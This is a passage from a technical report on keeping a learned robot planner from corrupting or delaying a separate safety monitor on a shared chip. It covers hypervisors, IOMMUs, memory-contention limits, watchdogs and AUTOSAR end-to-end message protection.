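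An integrator could avoid this collision by making the intermediate page numbers the same as the physical ones. The camera would then work correctly as long as its driver did, but nothing would stop it from accessing the wrong memory if the driver gave it a wrong address. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of protection implemented only in the cores.

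The usual remedy is an *IOMMU*, called an SMMU on Arm chips. QNX's *DMA device containment (smmuman)* explains that an IOMMU translates and controls devices' memory accesses much as the hypervisor's second table does for the cores. With an IOMMU, the camera's request to write to page 1300 goes to physical page 6300, and a request for page 4500 fails.

To choose the right table, the IOMMU must know which device is making the request. On Arm chips, each request carries a Stream ID for this purpose. Arm lets chip makers decide how to assign these IDs, and Cunha and colleagues found that most wire them permanently to particular devices or connections. They also report that in practice the SMMU covers only some of the devices that can access memory. A chip's data sheet may therefore list an SMMU even though a device the planner needs bypasses it.

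Many chips also have *bus firewalls*, which guard a particular region of memory or a peripheral by checking every request that arrives there, whereas an IOMMU controls requests as they leave a device. Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* (2022) describes firewalls on the company's automotive chips that allow or block a request based on its address and attributes, such as whether it is a read or a write. A firewall around the monitor's memory would stop the camera's stray write even if the camera had no IOMMU.

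Firewalls also rely on identifiers, and chips vary in how many groups of requesters they can distinguish. Cunha and colleagues list several that distinguish only two, many of them based on Arm's TrustZone, which marks each request as secure or non-secure. NXP's i.MX 9x processors distinguish up to 16 groups, and Infineon's TC4 microcontrollers up to 80. More groups do not always help, because a chip may still give several requesters the same identifier. In NXP's S32G automotive processors, all the main cores in a cluster share one. A firewall therefore cannot tell the monitor from the planner if both run on cores in the same cluster, and only the hypervisor's table separates their software. Renesas's Synergy chips put several requesters into one group, so a low-integrity device can inherit permissions meant for a more trustworthy one.

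Chip designers using RISC-V, an open processor architecture, are trying to agree on common methods before their products diverge in the same way. Cunha and colleagues compared three proposals and found that they overlap. One of them, IOPMP, specifies how to check a request but not how to label it, so chip makers would again have to invent their own labeling schemes.

### Graphics processors and neural accelerators

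A learned planner depends on a graphics processor or neural accelerator, which constantly reads the network's weights from memory and writes results back. Like other devices with direct memory access, it can be assigned to the AI partition by the hypervisor and restricted by the IOMMU to the same memory as the planner's cores. The device can then corrupt the planner's data but not the monitor's.

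Many graphics processors also have their own page table, which keeps the programs running on them out of each other's memory. This table can't be relied on to protect the monitor, because the driver that fills it in is part of Linux. A bug in Linux could change its entries, as with Linux's table in the worked example, so limiting the memory that the whole device can reach requires a table that the hypervisor controls.

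If the chip has no IOMMU for a device, the hypervisor can intercept the driver's commands and check every address before passing them on. Cunha and colleagues consider such methods increasingly inadequate where delays must be short or safety is at stake. Checking addresses is even harder with a graphics processor, because it reads long lists of commands directly from memory, and the hypervisor would have to interpret every command that contains an address.

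Sharing an accelerator is more difficult than giving it to one partition. Suppose the monitor also used the graphics processor to help process laser scans. If the device sends all its requests under one identifier, the IOMMU applies the same permissions to all of them, whichever partition submitted the work. The device would need access to both partitions' memory, so a faulty command from the planner could overwrite the monitor's data. It is far simpler to write a monitor that runs entirely on its own core, as the warehouse robot's does.

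### Fixed shares and shared drivers

Hypervisors differ in how many devices they let partitions share. *Static partitioning* avoids sharing as far as possible. Martins and Pinto define it by three properties: each virtual core has a physical core to itself, the hypervisor assigns all memory when the system is built or started, and each device and its interrupts belong to one virtual machine. Bao and Jailhouse were designed for static partitioning. Xen was designed for servers and desktops and can be set up in a similar way, but *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) notes that administrators can still add, remove or move virtual machines while Xen is running.

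Jailhouse is unusual in that Linux boots first, with control of the whole machine, and then loads the hypervisor. Jailhouse takes over the hardware and turns the running Linux system into a virtual machine called the *root cell*. To create another partition, it takes some cores, memory and devices away from Linux and gives them to the new cell. From then on, it blocks other cells from accessing them unless the configuration allows sharing. Because Linux has already initialized the hardware, Jailhouse needs almost no drivers of its own.

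Ramsauer and colleagues tested the design on a multicopter, which is similar to the warehouse robot. They used a four-core Nvidia board and gave the flight controller two cores and the connections to its sensors. The other two cores handled less critical work, such as wireless communication and camera tracking. They only had to adapt the flight control software to the board. The test shows that existing control software can run beside Linux while using its own devices. However, the critical side also ran a version of Linux, which would be hard to certify.

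The drawback of Jailhouse for a safety monitor is the root cell, which loads the other cells' software into memory before they start. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), which examines Jailhouse against ISO 26262, notes that the root cell cannot be removed. If the planner runs in the root cell, the monitor depends on the planner's copy of Linux to load it correctly. According to Martins and Pinto, the root cell is arguably part of what every partition has to trust. An integrator would at least want an independent check that the monitor's code in memory is the code its developers approved.

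Bao's developers wrote it from scratch to remove this dependence. It needs only the chip's firmware and a bootloader, and it starts each guest directly. Martins and Pinto compared the size of the code in 2023:

| Hypervisor | Lines of code | What else a partition depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bao | About 8,400 | Firmware |
| Jailhouse | About 9,900, plus 2,200 in a Linux module | The Linux root cell |
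| Xen, without its usual privileged machine | About 67,000 | A privileged machine, if the system needs Xen's richer features |
| seL4 with its virtual machine software | About 14,800 in the kernel and 40,200 outside it | Its own copy of the virtual machine software |

The totals alone can mislead because, in the seL4 design, each virtual machine has its own copy of the 40,200 lines, and a bug in the planner's copy cannot reach the monitor's. The two virtual machines share only the kernel, which has a mathematical proof of correctness, although in 2023 the proof did not cover multicore configurations. For certification, everything the monitor depends on must still have at least the monitor's safety level.

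The same rule applies to shared drivers. In Xen's usual arrangement, a privileged virtual machine, typically running Linux, operates the devices and manages the other machines. This uses hardware efficiently, since two guests can share one network adapter. But if the monitor receives its sensor data that way, it depends on the privileged machine's driver and the Linux kernel around it, so both would have to meet the monitor's safety level.

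Static partitioning does not prevent mistakes in assigning devices. Bao does not check that a device belongs to only one guest, and Jailhouse lets cells share a device's registers without controlling which cell uses them when. Both hypervisors enforce the configuration they receive, even if it assigns the brakes to the wrong partition.

A safety monitor needs control of the brakes as much as it needs protected memory. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Jailhouse to divide a robot controller into three partitions: one for Linux, one for real-time motor control and one for safety. The safety partition directly controls the circuits that enable the motors, apply the brakes and trigger an emergency stop, so it can stop the robot whatever the other two partitions command. If Linux controlled those circuits, the monitor could calculate the right stopping distance in fully protected memory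 and still be unable to stop the robot. The paper's experiments measured timing and did not test this assignment of devices, so it is only a sensible proposal.

### Protection inside one operating system

An operating system can also protect memory without a hypervisor. AUTOSAR's operating system for cars can place groups of programs in separate memory partitions, and the hardware blocks programs from writing outside their own partition. This may be enough for small controllers running software from known suppliers.

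The protection has gaps that matter for a learned planner. It does not apply to programs marked as trusted, which may run with full privileges. AUTOSAR's basic software, which includes the drivers and communication services, typically runs in one trusted partition, and the specification does not separate basic software with different safety levels. Protection between tasks within one partition is optional. Linux has a similar weakness on a larger scale because its kernel and most of its drivers, usually including the graphics driver, run with full privileges. A bug in any of them could overwrite the memory of a monitor running on the same system. Under a hypervisor, the second page table would confine the damage to the AI partition.

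According to *Interference-free Operating System* (2024), some robot developers want to stay with one Linux system because virtualization usually slows communication, moving old software to a new system is expensive, and programs inside a virtual machine can still disturb each other. The paper cites an experiment in which virtualization increased round-trip message delay and task wake-up time by more than 200%.

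These are good reasons not to split a planner across several virtual machines, but they matter less when the only other partition is a small monitor. On a chip with no competing load, Martins and Pinto found that a notification from one virtual machine took 1.5 microseconds to reach another under Jailhouse and 18 microseconds under seL4, the slowest of the four. Even 18 microseconds is less than 0.2% of the warehouse monitor's 10 ms cycle. Real-time versions of Linux still need a memory boundary because, as Yen and colleagues point out, the standard real-time extension improves response times but provides no spatial isolation.

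TrustZone offers a third approach on Arm chips. Lucas, Chappuis and colleagues, in *VOSYSmonitor, a TrustZone-based Hypervisor for ISO 26262 Mixed-critical System*, run a real-time operating system in the secure half of the chip and Linux in the other half. Linux cannot access secure memory, but secure software can access everything. This one-way protection is enough for freedom from interference. A more serious limit is that TrustZone creates only two domains, so it cannot by itself provide the separation Rushby recommended between the monitor and other certified software.

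### Controls that serve both partitions

Some parts of a chip, most clearly the interrupt controller, cannot simply be assigned to one partition. A device sends an *interrupt* when it needs attention, for instance when a new laser scan is ready, and the controller passes it to one of the cores. On Arm chips, a central part called the distributor holds the settings for every interrupt, including its priority and which core receives it. If Linux could change these settings freely, one wrong write could send the scanner's interrupt to one of the planner's cores or disable it.

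Page tables cannot separate the guests' interrupts, because they control access only to whole pages, and a single register in the distributor can hold the on-off switches for 32 different interrupts. The hypervisor therefore traps every guest access to the distributor, checks which interrupts it concerns, and carries out only the permitted part. Jailhouse and Bao both have to do this, although they aim to intervene as little as possible once the guests are running. In the 2020 version of Bao, supporting the interrupt controller took about 750 lines of code, more than managing memory did. The monitor's safety depends on this code, so assessors have to examine it as closely as the page tables.

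Clocks, resets and power are less visible but can do as much harm. Many circuits on a chip stop working when their clock stops, and Linux routinely switches off clocks that none of its own drivers are using. The scanner's interface belongs to the safety partition, so Linux may treat its clock as unused. If Linux can reach the clock's register, it could disable the monitor's only sensor as part of normal power saving. The registers for different devices often lie on the same page, and Martins and Pinto identify this as a critical problem for designs that give guests direct control of devices. On some chips, a separate management processor controls the clocks without taking virtual machines into account, so it might carry out the same request.

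The hypervisor could handle these requests itself and refuse any that affect the other partition. Bao already does something similar for requests to turn cores on and off, checking a guest's request before passing it to the firmware. Extending this to clocks and resets means adding chip-specific drivers to the hypervisor, which makes it larger and harder to certify. Martins and Pinto would prefer chip makers to provide separate controls in hardware. Texas Instruments has done this for one part of its automotive chips, the safety island, which has its own clock, reset and peripherals and can keep running when the rest of the chip has to restart.

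The last problem is sharing a device that both partitions need. The warehouse robot's planner and monitor both use the laser scanner, which connects through a network adapter. If both operating systems had access to the adapter's registers, each driver would change settings that the other relied on. If only Linux operated the adapter, the monitor would receive only the scans that Linux passed on. A third partition could run the driver for both, but that driver would have to meet the monitor's safety level.

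The best choice is usually to give the adapter to the safety partition and let the monitor send a copy of each scan to the planner. The monitor then receives its data first, and a crash in Linux does not interrupt it. However, the real-time operating system needs a certified driver for the adapter, and the monitor's core has to use some of its spare 6 ms in every cycle to copy scans. If this is too much, the builder can fit a second scanner that only the monitor uses.

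## Keeping the planner from delaying the monitor

Premise 2 is that the AI partition cannot delay the monitor beyond a known bound, and that the monitor still meets its deadline at that bound. Page tables and IOMMUs don't limit this delay, because they control which memory the planner may use but not how heavily it uses that memory.

### Timing faults in ISO 26262

Besides the memory faults, Annex D has a group for timing and execution. AUTOSAR lists five:

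- blocking of execution
- deadlocks, in which programs wait for each other indefinitely
- livelocks, in which programs keep reacting to each other without making progress
- incorrect allocation of execution time
- incorrect synchronization between software elements

The list in Annex D best fits a computer on which programs take turns on one core. An integrator can rule out most of these faults by giving the monitor its own core and making sure it never waits for a lock the planner holds. Contention for memory can still slow the monitor, and the list has no separate entry for this. The closest entry is incorrect allocation of execution time, since the integrator has allowed too little time for the monitor's work.

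### Worst-case execution time

The *worst-case execution time* of a task is the longest it can take on a given computer. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) calls an accurate estimate of it key evidence for certifying flight software. Engineers can look for the slowest path through the program when there is a single core, but with several cores the time also depends on what the other cores are doing. The paper warns that if all the cores compete for one limited resource, the chip may perform worse than a single core would.

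For the warehouse robot, let *C* be the time the monitor spends calculating and *W* the time it spends waiting for memory when nothing else is running. If contention makes each wait *k* times longer, the monitor needs

*T* = *C* + *k* · *W*

Suppose the monitor's 4 ms consist of 2 ms of calculation and 2 ms of waiting. If the waiting time is multiplied by *k* = 5, the monitor takes 2 + 5 × 2 = 12 ms and misses its 10 ms deadline, even though the planner has not accessed any of the monitor's memory. The monitor meets its deadline only if *k* is at most 4.

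The harm from a 12 ms run depends on how the monitor handles late scans. If it always processes the newest scan, it skips one in six. A person who steps out at the worst moment goes unnoticed for 32 ms instead of 20 ms, and the robot travels 48 mm in that time. If the monitor queues the scans, it falls another 2 ms behind with each one. After 1.2 seconds it is reacting to a scan that is 0.2 seconds old, and the robot has moved 0.3 m since the laser took it.

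### Where the waiting comes from

A *cache* is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Each core normally has its own small cache and shares a larger *last-level cache* with the other cores. When the planner loads new data, it can push the monitor's data out of the shared cache. The monitor must then fetch that data from main memory, which can take hundreds of processor cycles instead of a few.

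Reserving part of the shared cache for the monitor only partly prevents the planner from delaying it. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) explain that the cache also has two small sets of buffers. One tracks fetches in progress from main memory, and the other holds data being written back to it. When either set is full, no core can use the cache, even to access data already in it.

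Memory requests that miss the cache cross the *interconnect*, the on-chip network that joins the cores, the graphics processor and other devices to the memory controller. A request from the monitor may have to wait there behind many from the planner.

Main memory has its own bottleneck. It consists of *banks* that work in parallel, but each bank can serve only one request at a time and has to open a row of memory cells before reading from it. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, calculated what happens when every request needs a different row in the same bank. Each request delivers 64 bytes, and on typical low-power memory two requests must be about 60 ns apart, so the most the memory can deliver is

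64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB/s

The four computers tested have peak memory bandwidths of 12.8 to 204.8 GB/s. Each delivered only 0.9 to 1.3 GB/s when all requests went to one memory bank. Newer memory is hardly better, because the limit comes from the electrical properties of the memory cells.

Contention also slows the page-table lookups needed to translate addresses, including those used by devices. If the planner's graphics processor and the monitor's network adapter share an IOMMU, the graphics processor's translations can displace the adapter's and delay the arrival of a laser scan.

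On a robot with a learned planner, the graphics processor is likely to be the heaviest user of memory. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studied Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer in which 20 Arm cores and a graphics processor share one memory. A language model with 8 billion parameters read about 15 GB from memory for each token, or fragment of text, that it produced, using 205 to 220 GB/s of the memory's nominal bandwidth of 273 GB/s.

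A graphics processor can issue thousands of memory requests at once, far more than the cores can. In a separate test with a stream of graphics traffic, a core's average time to fetch a value rose from 126 to 284 ns. The core's cache misses hardly changed, so the delay came from main memory. When Zhang and Ma repeated their robot workload on a server whose graphics processor has its own memory, the language model did not slow the cores' tasks.

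### Interference channels in aviation guidance

Avionics engineers call these shared resources *interference channels*. EASA, the European aviation regulator, defines an interference channel as "a platform property that may cause interference between software ..." in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), quoted in *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024). The FAA, the US regulator, followed with *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193) in 2024. Green Hills Software, which sells real-time operating systems, calls the two documents substantially identical. Both deal with a problem that DO-178C, published in 2011, does not address.

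Neither document is binding, and EASA accepts other methods that ensure an equivalent level of safety. An aircraft maker who follows the guidance assesses how each interference channel affects the software, mitigates the channels that matter and verifies that the mitigation works. Rapita Systems notes that mitigation can reduce verification work but never replaces it. If the mitigation achieves robust partitioning, the maker may analyse and verify each component separately.

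Some channels are undocumented, and Rapita Systems says that engineers have to discover them. This can be difficult for the chips that robots use. Sullivan and colleagues had to run experiments to learn how each of their computers distributes addresses among memory banks. For the Jetson Orin AGX, an Nvidia computer for robots, they could only estimate some of the memory's properties because they found no public information.

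### How large the slowdowns are

Published figures range from about 2 to several hundred, and much of the difference comes from the programs that the researchers chose.

| Study | Computer | Program measured | Competing load | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechtel and Yun, 2019 | Raspberry Pi 3 (four Cortex-A53 cores) | Reads data that fits in the shared cache | Three cores writing to memory nonstop | Up to 346 times |
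| Martins and Pinto, 2023 | Zynq UltraScale+ (four Cortex-A53 cores) | Automotive and industrial benchmarks under four hypervisors | A virtual machine with two cores writing nonstop | Up to about 2.3 times |
| Sullivan and colleagues, 2026 | Raspberry Pi 5 (four Cortex-A76 cores) | Reads an array too large for the cache | Three cores writing to one memory bank | Up to 88 times |
| Zhang and Ma, 2026 | DGX Spark (20 Arm cores) | Obstacle mapping, stereo vision and similar tasks | A language model on the graphics processor | 1.7 to 2.5 times |

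The Raspberry Pi 3 and the Zynq chip have the same type of core, so the workloads probably explain most of the gap between their results. Bechtel and Yun measured a program that only read from the shared cache, and they wrote the competing programs to fill the cache's buffers. The benchmarks on the Zynq chip imitate software such as airbag controllers, which also spends time calculating. Martins and Pinto caution that a more finely tuned load could have caused more interference than theirs did.

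The figure of 346 is now mainly of historical interest, because it depends on details of an older chip. In 2019, the same load had no significant effect on the still older Raspberry Pi 2. But newer designs still have the problem. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Bechtel and Yun, 2020) presents stronger versions of the load for two more complex processors. On the Raspberry Pi 5, the competing programs caused the 88-fold slowdown while writing less than 440 MB/s, under 3% of the memory's peak rate. Programs that read from all the banks used the most bandwidth but caused the least slowdown.

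The DGX Spark result matters most for robots because the load was an ordinary language model running beside ordinary robot software, not one designed to cause interference. The warehouse monitor can tolerate a total slowdown of at most a factor of 2.5, so the worst of these results would leave it no margin. The assumption that memory waits become five times longer is also realistic for a program that reads a lot of data. One processor thread could read 30 GB/s by itself but only 6.6 GB/s beside the language model, a slowdown by a factor of about 4.5.

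Contention can also delay the monitor's start. Martins and Pinto measured the time between an interrupt and a program's response to it. This was about 0.2 microseconds without a hypervisor. With a hypervisor and a competing load, the average ranged from 7 microseconds under Bao to 86 under seL4, mainly because the load had pushed the hypervisor's code and data out of the shared cache. Even 86 microseconds is less than 1% of the warehouse monitor's cycle, but it is almost a tenth of the cycle of a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second.

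Yen and colleagues tested a robot-arm motor controller of this kind on a chip with four Cortex-A55 cores. They recorded ten minutes of its network messages while perception software ran on the same system, then replayed the workload with the controller in its own partition.

| Deviation from the normal 1 ms cycle | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.6 µs | 1.95 µs |
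| 99th percentile | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Largest | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Share of cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | 0 |

This is good evidence that partitioning steadies a real robot controller. It does not show how much of the gain came from dedicated cores and how much from less memory contention, and it covers only one kind of workload.

The controller missed no cycles in either recording, but ten minutes is too short to establish a worst case. If misses occur independently, seeing none in ten minutes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 18 an hour.

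### Dividing the shared cache

*Cache colouring* reserves part of the shared cache for each partition without special hardware. The physical address of a piece of data determines where in the cache it can go, and the hypervisor chooses which physical pages each partition receives. It sorts the pages into groups, called colours, that never compete for the same place in the cache, and gives the monitor and the planner different colours. If a 1 MiB cache can hold each piece of data in any of 16 places, and the pages are 4 KiB, the number of colours is

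1 MiB / (16 × 4 KiB) = 16

Cache colouring slowed Martins and Pinto's benchmarks by up to 20% even when nothing else was running, because each partition has less cache and the hypervisor can no longer use large pages. Colouring also removes only part of the interference. Under a competing load, one benchmark took about 105% longer than normal without colouring and 58% longer with it. Interrupt response times improved more, returning almost to their unloaded level once the Bao hypervisor had its own colour.

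The cache's internal buffers explain part of the delay that remains after colouring. When Bechtel and Yun divided the cache on the Raspberry Pi 3, the measured program's miss rate fell from 20% to 0.3%, but the program ran about as slowly as before. Colouring is therefore useful, but it can't provide the bound that premise 2 requires.

### Limiting memory traffic

MemGuard, a Linux kernel module, limits how many memory accesses each core can make in a short interval, such as 1 ms. A hardware counter tracks the accesses, and a core that reaches its limit must wait for the next interval. On a robot, the hypervisor should enforce the limit, because a fault in the planner's copy of Linux could disable a limit that Linux enforces on itself. In 2023 an unofficial version of Jailhouse included such a feature, and Bao's developers were working on one.

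Bechtel and Yun extended MemGuard with separate budgets for memory reads and writes. Writes had caused the worst blocking, but limiting reads slows ordinary programs more than limiting writes does. A strict limit on writes alone could therefore protect the monitor without slowing the planner much.

Memory banks make it hard to choose a bandwidth budget, because an integrator who does not know how the planner's data is spread over the banks has to assume that it all falls on one. In a simulation of a four-core chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit three cores to 53 MB/s to keep the slowdown on the fourth to about 10%. Without a limit, the three cores could use more than 5 GB/s.

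The proposed hardware applies the budget to each bank separately. With eight banks, this made ordinary programs on the limited cores run 5.74 times faster on average than under a single overall budget, with nearly the same protection. The extra circuits enlarged the simulated chip by less than 0.5% and reduced its top clock speed by 3%. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) had already applied the idea to the banks of a shared cache.

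Even separate budgets for each memory bank would be too small for a large learned planner. As a rough extrapolation, 53 MB/s for each of the 256 banks in a Jetson Orin AGX totals 13.6 GB/s. At that rate, the language model on the DGX Spark would take over a second per token instead of about 70 ms. MemGuard also counts only memory accesses from the CPU cores, so it does not limit the graphics processor.

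### Hardware quality of service

Arm's *Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring*, or MPAM, moves the limits into hardware. Each memory request carries a label that identifies its partition. Caches and memory controllers that support MPAM can use the label to reserve cache space for a partition or to set its minimum and maximum bandwidth. Requests from devices can carry labels too, so MPAM could in principle limit a graphics processor as well as the cores.

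A designer can't count on having MPAM. Sullivan and colleagues describe it as still in the early stages of adoption, and it has no controls for individual banks. They suggest that chip makers could treat the existing bandwidth setting as a budget for each bank, which would need no change to the standard. Zhang and Ma found that the DGX Spark's firmware does not enable MPAM, although the Linux kernel has a driver for it.

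Other hardware controls may favour a planner on the graphics processor over a monitor on the cores. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes how the Jetson Orin Nano reserves memory bandwidth for work on its graphics processor, while software on the cores has to compete for the bus.

### Taking turns

The simplest way to avoid contention is to stop the planner while the monitor runs. Fixed time slots do this on a single core, but on a multi-core chip the planner's cores and the graphics processor must all pause at the same moment. The warehouse monitor runs for 4 ms in every 10 ms, so the planner would lose 40% of its time.

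Graphics processors make this harder because they cannot stop work they have started. Zhang and Ma tried to pause the AI models whenever a time-critical task was running, using a command in the software that runs the models. The command takes effect only after the model's current pass, which lasts about 70 ms for one token and 285 ms for one camera image. In their main test, the worst-affected task missed 84.8% of its deadlines.

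Their own scheduler, Ripple, runs the neural network one layer at a time and starts a layer only if the time-critical tasks can absorb the delay. In their tests, every task missed at most 2% of its deadlines, and the models still made reasonable progress. This is an advance for robot software, but it isn't enough for a safety monitor. The warehouse monitor has 100 deadlines a second, so missing 2% would mean two misses every second. Ripple also relies on the AI software to wait for permission, which a faulty planner might not do.

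Dividing the work by layer is also too coarse for the warehouse robot. A single layer of the language model took up to 8.4 ms, but the monitor leaves gaps of only 6 ms. A designer who wants strict time slots would have to divide the work more finely or use a smaller model.

### Making the monitor need less memory

The monitor's developers can also reduce *W*, the time the monitor spends waiting for memory. In Zhang and Ma's test, a calculation that used no memory ran at full speed alongside the graphics traffic. A scan of 1,000 distances at 4 bytes each takes up 4 KB, which fits in the 32 KB private cache typical of a small Arm core. If careful programming cut the monitor's waiting time from 2 ms to 0.5 ms, the monitor could tolerate waits 16 times longer than normal instead of 4 times.

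This is probably the easiest protection to add, and it works whatever the planner does with its share of the memory. It cannot eliminate the waiting, because each new scan still arrives through main memory. A safety island with its own memory reduces the waiting further, but it ties the design to a particular chip.

### Detecting a late monitor

A designer who cannot guarantee that the monitor will run on time can still keep the system safe when the monitor is late. AUTOSAR describes a *Watchdog Manager* that receives a report each time a program reaches a set checkpoint in its code. *Alive supervision* checks that a repeating task runs neither too often nor too rarely. *Deadline supervision* measures the time between two checkpoints, but checks it only when the program reaches the second one, so it cannot by itself detect a monitor that hangs before that point.

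AUTOSAR's operating system can also limit how long a task runs or holds a lock. These limits keep a task from monopolizing a core, but they don't restrict its use of memory, so a planner could stay within them and still slow a monitor on another core.

The final safeguard is a *hardware watchdog*, a timer that resets the chip unless software restarts it regularly. Suppose the warehouse monitor restarts its watchdog after every scan it finishes, and the timer runs out after 20 ms. The last scan may already have been 10 ms old when the monitor finished it, so the brakes engage at most 30 ms after a person steps out. The robot travels 45 mm in that time, compared with 30 mm when everything works. A reset stops the monitor as well as the planner, so the brakes must engage by themselves when the chip restarts. The planner must also be unable to restart the timer.

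A watchdog turns an unknown delay into a known one, a kind of control that IEC 61508 accepts. The drawback is lower availability. If heavy traffic makes the monitor late every few minutes, the robot stops every few minutes, and its owner will want a longer timeout. A watchdog is also less useful on a machine that cannot simply stop.

### When the planner changes

Suppose the robot's maker runs the monitor beside the current planner for a month, and the monitor never takes longer than 9 ms. That result applies only to that combination of monitor, chip and planner version. A larger model reads more data for every decision, and even the same model reads different amounts depending on its input. Zhang and Ma found that their language model read its weights about 1.6 times to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens, but 18.9 times for one of 16,384.

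A fixed estimate can fail badly when memory traffic changes. In one test of Ripple, two programs that read heavily from memory were added. One robot task missed at most about 1% of its deadlines when Ripple adjusted its settings, but 60% to 67% when a version of Ripple kept its original settings. The change in traffic came from the cores rather than from a new model, but a model update could alter the traffic just as abruptly.

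Engineers could avoid repeating the tests after each update by testing with an artificial load heavier than any planner's, but only if they knew which load was the worst. This is difficult to determine because the most harmful programs on the Raspberry Pi 5 produced the least traffic, and their effect depended on which bank held their data. An update that only rearranges the planner's memory could therefore slow the monitor more than one that doubles the model's size.

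A limit that the hypervisor or the hardware enforces is more dependable, because the bound on the monitor's delay then doesn't depend on the model. The limit has to cover the graphics processor as well as the cores, and the DGX Spark offers no direct way to set one. On a chip like that, the robot's maker has to repeat the timing tests with every new planner and rely on the watchdog to catch any delays the tests miss.

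## What may cross between the partitions

Premise 3 is that the monitor checks whatever it receives from the AI partition, so that a false, late or missing message cannot make it act unsafely. The premise is needed because the planner would be useless if it were completely isolated. Its commands have to reach the motors, and the monitor has to check them on the way.

Standard techniques can detect most messages that change or go missing in transit, but not a message that was already wrong when the planner sent it.

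### Communication faults in ISO 26262

Annex D lists ten faults in the exchange of information. AUTOSAR names mechanisms that can detect seven of them. The examples are invented.

| Fault | Example on the warehouse robot | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The monitor receives the same command twice | Counter |
| Loss | A command to slow down never arrives | Counter, timeout |
| Delay | A command arrives 200 ms late | Timeout |
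| Insertion | An extra command appears in the stream | Counter, data ID |
| Masquerade or incorrect addressing | The monitor accepts a diagnostic message as a speed command | Data ID |
| Incorrect sequence | Two commands arrive in the wrong order | Counter |
| Corruption | A flipped bit changes the commanded speed | Checksum |

The other three are a sender giving different information to different receivers, information that reaches only some receivers, and blocked access to a channel. A receiver can detect the first only by comparing its copy with another receiver's. A timeout reveals a blocked channel, because messages stop arriving.

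### End-to-end protection

In *end-to-end protection*, the sender adds control data to each message, and the receiver checks that data. The receiver will probably detect any damage to the message along the way, so the software and hardware between them do not have to be reliable. AUTOSAR specifies such a protocol for safety requirements up to ASIL D and allows its use between virtual machines on one chip.

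The sender increases a counter by one with every message. It then calculates a checksum from the data, the counter and a number that identifies the stream of messages (the *data ID*). The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results.

AUTOSAR offers several versions, called profiles. Profile 1 has a 4-bit counter and an 8-bit checksum, while Profile 4 has a 16-bit counter and a 32-bit checksum. If a fault scrambles a message completely at random, an *n*-bit checksum still matches with probability 1/2ⁿ. With one scrambled message an hour, an 8-bit checksum would let one through about every 11 days, and a 32-bit checksum about once in 490,000 years.

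Real faults are not completely random, so these figures are only a guide. *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) noted that the specification gave limited insight into how many faults its first two profiles would detect. AUTOSAR leaves users to show that a profile is good enough for their system.

AUTOSAR's *Requirements on E2E* (2020) requires the receiver to check for new data on its own schedule to detect timeouts, without waiting for a trigger from software it needs protection against. The receiver gives each valid message an age of zero and adds one at every check. If it can tolerate 160 ms without new data and messages normally arrive every 20 ms, it stops using a message when its age reaches 160/20 = 8.

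Suppose the warehouse planner sends a command every 10 ms and the monitor tolerates a gap of 50 ms. The monitor then brakes after five checks without a new command. The planner must send a command in every cycle, even if nothing has changed, because the protocol may not detect lost or delayed messages if they are sent irregularly.

### A wrong message that passes every check

The planner's false speed report from the earlier example would pass all of these checks. Its data ID is correct, its counter is one higher than the previous message's, and its checksum matches because the sender calculated it from the false speed. End-to-end protection compares a message with its own control data and with earlier messages, but it does not compare the reported speed with the actual speed of the wheels.

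*Requirements on E2E* states this assumption explicitly. In normal operation the sender "ensures that it sends out valid data, only", and after an internal fault it must mark the data as invalid or send nothing. A learned planner cannot be guaranteed to do this, because a neural network produces an output for almost any input, often with no reliable sign that the output is wrong.

Old data can pass too. AUTOSAR warns that its profiles do not guarantee that data is current, because they contain no time stamps. If the robot's camera freezes and the planner keeps processing the last image, every message has a new counter value but describes an old scene.

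Cryptography does not help here either. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) lists authentication of communication partners as a security feature that can support safety, but a message carrying the false speed would pass authentication because the AI partition did send it.

The monitor should treat the planner's commands differently from its statements of fact. A command is a proposal, so the monitor can use its own measurements to calculate what would happen if the robot obeyed. It can refuse the command if the result would be dangerous, however the planner arrived at it. A reported speed, however, can be checked only against another source. Premise 3 is therefore much easier to meet if only commands cross from the planner to the monitor.

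Even a good check on commands has a limited purpose. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing run-time filters focus mainly on requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying within the drivable area. They do not check whether a command will still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints or avoid restricted areas later. A similar monitor in a warehouse would check whether the robot might hit someone, but not whether it was delivering boxes to the right shelf.

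### One-way buffers

On a shared chip, messages usually cross through memory that both partitions can reach. It is safer to use two buffers, each writable by only one partition. The safety partition writes laser data to one buffer, which the AI partition can only read. The AI partition writes commands to the other, which the monitor only reads. A stray write by the planner in the AI partition can then corrupt its commands but not the laser data.

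Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a rover that uses buffers of this kind. Each buffer holds several messages and has separate positions for reading and writing, so one side can write a new message while the other reads an earlier one. The delay was small, with more than 99% of 10,000 round trips with a 64-byte message taking 10 microseconds or less.

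Even with one-way access, the planner can change a command while the monitor is checking it. The monitor might approve a speed of 0.5 m/s and then read 1.5 m/s from the same place when it passes the command on. To prevent this, the monitor should copy the command into its own memory, check the copy and use only that copy.

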